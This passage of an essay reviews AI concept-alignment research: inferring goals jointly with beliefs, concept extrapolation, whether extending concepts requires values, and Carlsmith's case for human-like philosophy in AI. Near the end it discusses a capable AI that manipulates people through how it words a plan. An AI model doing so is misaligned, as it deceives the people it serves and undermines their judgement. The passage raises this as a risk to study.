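The least demanding standard is that a model should make the same judgments people already make. This is easy to test, but it doesn't cover cases people haven't judged, which is where rival concepts disagree. Rane, Bruna and colleagues (2024) reject this standard in *Concept Alignment*, using an example from Quine. A linguist hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" while pointing at a rabbit. The word could mean a rabbit, an undetached part of a rabbit or a brief stage in a rabbit's life, and any pointing would fit all three.

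They propose that models should share the conceptual structure behind people's words. Psychologists would find out what understanding of an apple, for example, people normally share, including what it looks like and how it feels to bite one. Developers would then require a model to have at least that much understanding. The model should also adjust its understanding during a conversation, as a person does on learning that the apple is green.

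*Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) shows what can go wrong without shared concepts. It studies inverse reinforcement learning, in which an observer infers what someone wants from what they do. In one example, Alice prefers a bakery to a fast-food restaurant, but the bakery is in a courtyard that she can reach only through an unlocked building. She thinks all the buildings are locked, so she goes to the restaurant. An observer who assumes she knows the way will conclude that she prefers fast food.

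The remedy is to infer Alice's reward *R* together with *T̃*, her picture of how the world works, from her path ζ:

$$P(R,\tilde T\mid\zeta)\;\propto\;P(\zeta\mid R,\tilde T)\,P(R,\tilde T).$$

Suppose the observer initially thinks Alice is equally likely to prefer either place and, independently, equally likely to know or not know about the building. A trip to the restaurant rules out only one of the four combinations, that she prefers the bakery and knows about the building. The probability that she prefers the restaurant therefore rises only to two-thirds. If she later goes to the bakery on a day when the courtyard gate is open, only the correct combination remains, that she prefers the bakery and doesn't know about the building.

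Rane and colleagues tested this in simulated mazes, where light squares called notches represented unlocked buildings. In the hardest scenario, the simulated walker ignored the notches and could reach the preferred goal in only one of three mazes. The ordinary method inferred the wrong preference with high confidence, while the joint method inferred the right one. Of 100 people who watched the same paths, 70% got this scenario right and at least 98% got each of the other three right. But the instructions had told them that notches are easy to miss, so the experiment doesn't show that they would have considered this possibility on their own.

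The example also makes the problem look easier than it is. Rane and colleagues built the one relevant difference into their model by hand, and they acknowledge that real situations have countless more. More seriously, Alice is mistaken about a door, which is a factual error that can be corrected, and she could have the same concept of a building as everyone else. Knowing what she believes doesn't tell an observer how to apply a concept to a case it leaves unsettled, and the standard of normal human understanding gives little guidance where people's understanding varies.

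### Does extending a concept take values?

Stuart Armstrong's concept extrapolation, which gave the CoinRun agent its second attempt at the coin, also rests on the philosophical claim that extending a concept well is a skill people have to some degree and AI systems need. A system may drop a concept that no longer helps it predict anything. But a system meant to protect humans can't drop "human" just because the word doesn't appear in physics, so something has to take over that concept's role.

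In CoinRun, a person could choose between the candidate rewards because the goal of the game was already to get the coin. When a concept is open, the choice partly creates the answer. Two people could choose differently without either misunderstanding the old concept, and the method would extend it differently for each of them.

*Learning Extensible Human Concepts Requires Human Values* makes a stronger claim about plans in which an AI system answers factual questions and people make the value judgements. Developers might train such a system on neutral questions, such as whether a diamond is on its pedestal. The post argues that people revise their concepts in strange enough situations, that their values affect the revisions, and that a dataset of neutral questions leaves those values out. A system could therefore learn people's present concepts perfectly and still fail to predict how people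 would extend them.

The case of "mother" supports this, since a court deciding who counts as the mother may consider the child's welfare or the agreement the adults made. But chemists came to define gold by its atomic number because that explained more, and a system could anticipate such a change without knowing much about what people value. A system could also avoid the disputed word by reporting which woman supplied the egg and which carried the child, and leaving people to decide what to call them. This is probably the best reply to the post, although in a complicated case the system would still have to choose which details to report, and that depends on what people care about. Even if the argument succeeds, it shows only that the system needs information about human values, not that it must hold them.

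### What people would endorse on reflection

In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (2026), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes here for himself, wants AI systems to be able and disposed to extend concepts in human-like ways that people would endorse on reflection. He compares people's intuitions about familiar cases to training data. Philosophers propose a principle that fits these intuitions, test it on unusual cases, and revise the principle or the intuitions until the two agree. Carlsmith expects advanced AI systems to acquire the ability by default, so he worries more about the disposition.

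He calls this philosophy "human-like" instead of "correct" because there may be no objectively right way to extend some concepts. For example, there may be no objectively right answer to whether it is acceptable to use pigs in medical experiments, but people can still care a great deal about how an AI system decides the question.

Carlsmith's main example is manipulation. A highly capable system might know that people would approve of a plan described one way and reject the same plan described another way. It couldn't resolve its doubt by asking them, because its choice of wording would steer their answer. Carlsmith thinks systematic manipulation of this kind could be catastrophic. But he doesn't think a system's concepts must match human ones perfectly in general. Seeing that killing everyone is wrong doesn't require subtle philosophy, and a system with a slightly inhuman concept of honesty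 could still behave honestly in the cases that matter.

Carlsmith acknowledges that different people might endorse different extensions even after reflection, and he leaves open whose reflection should count. One commenter argues that people disagree so much that much of human philosophy must be wrong. Developers would then have to either impose their own tradition on everyone or somehow reproduce the whole range of traditions, and the commenter finds neither option acceptable.

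A system would also have to learn how people reflect from examples of their reflection, and more than one method of reflecting will fit those examples. This difficulty resembles the sceptic's reply about "count". Two methods could give the same answers on every argument philosophers have had so far but different answers about a form of influence no one has yet encountered. Carlsmith suggests training on good examples, having the best human philosophers judge the results, and studying how systems reflect when given the chance. Those studies could expose some wrong methods, but in the cases he worries about most, the judges may not understand the question well enough to say which method went wrong.
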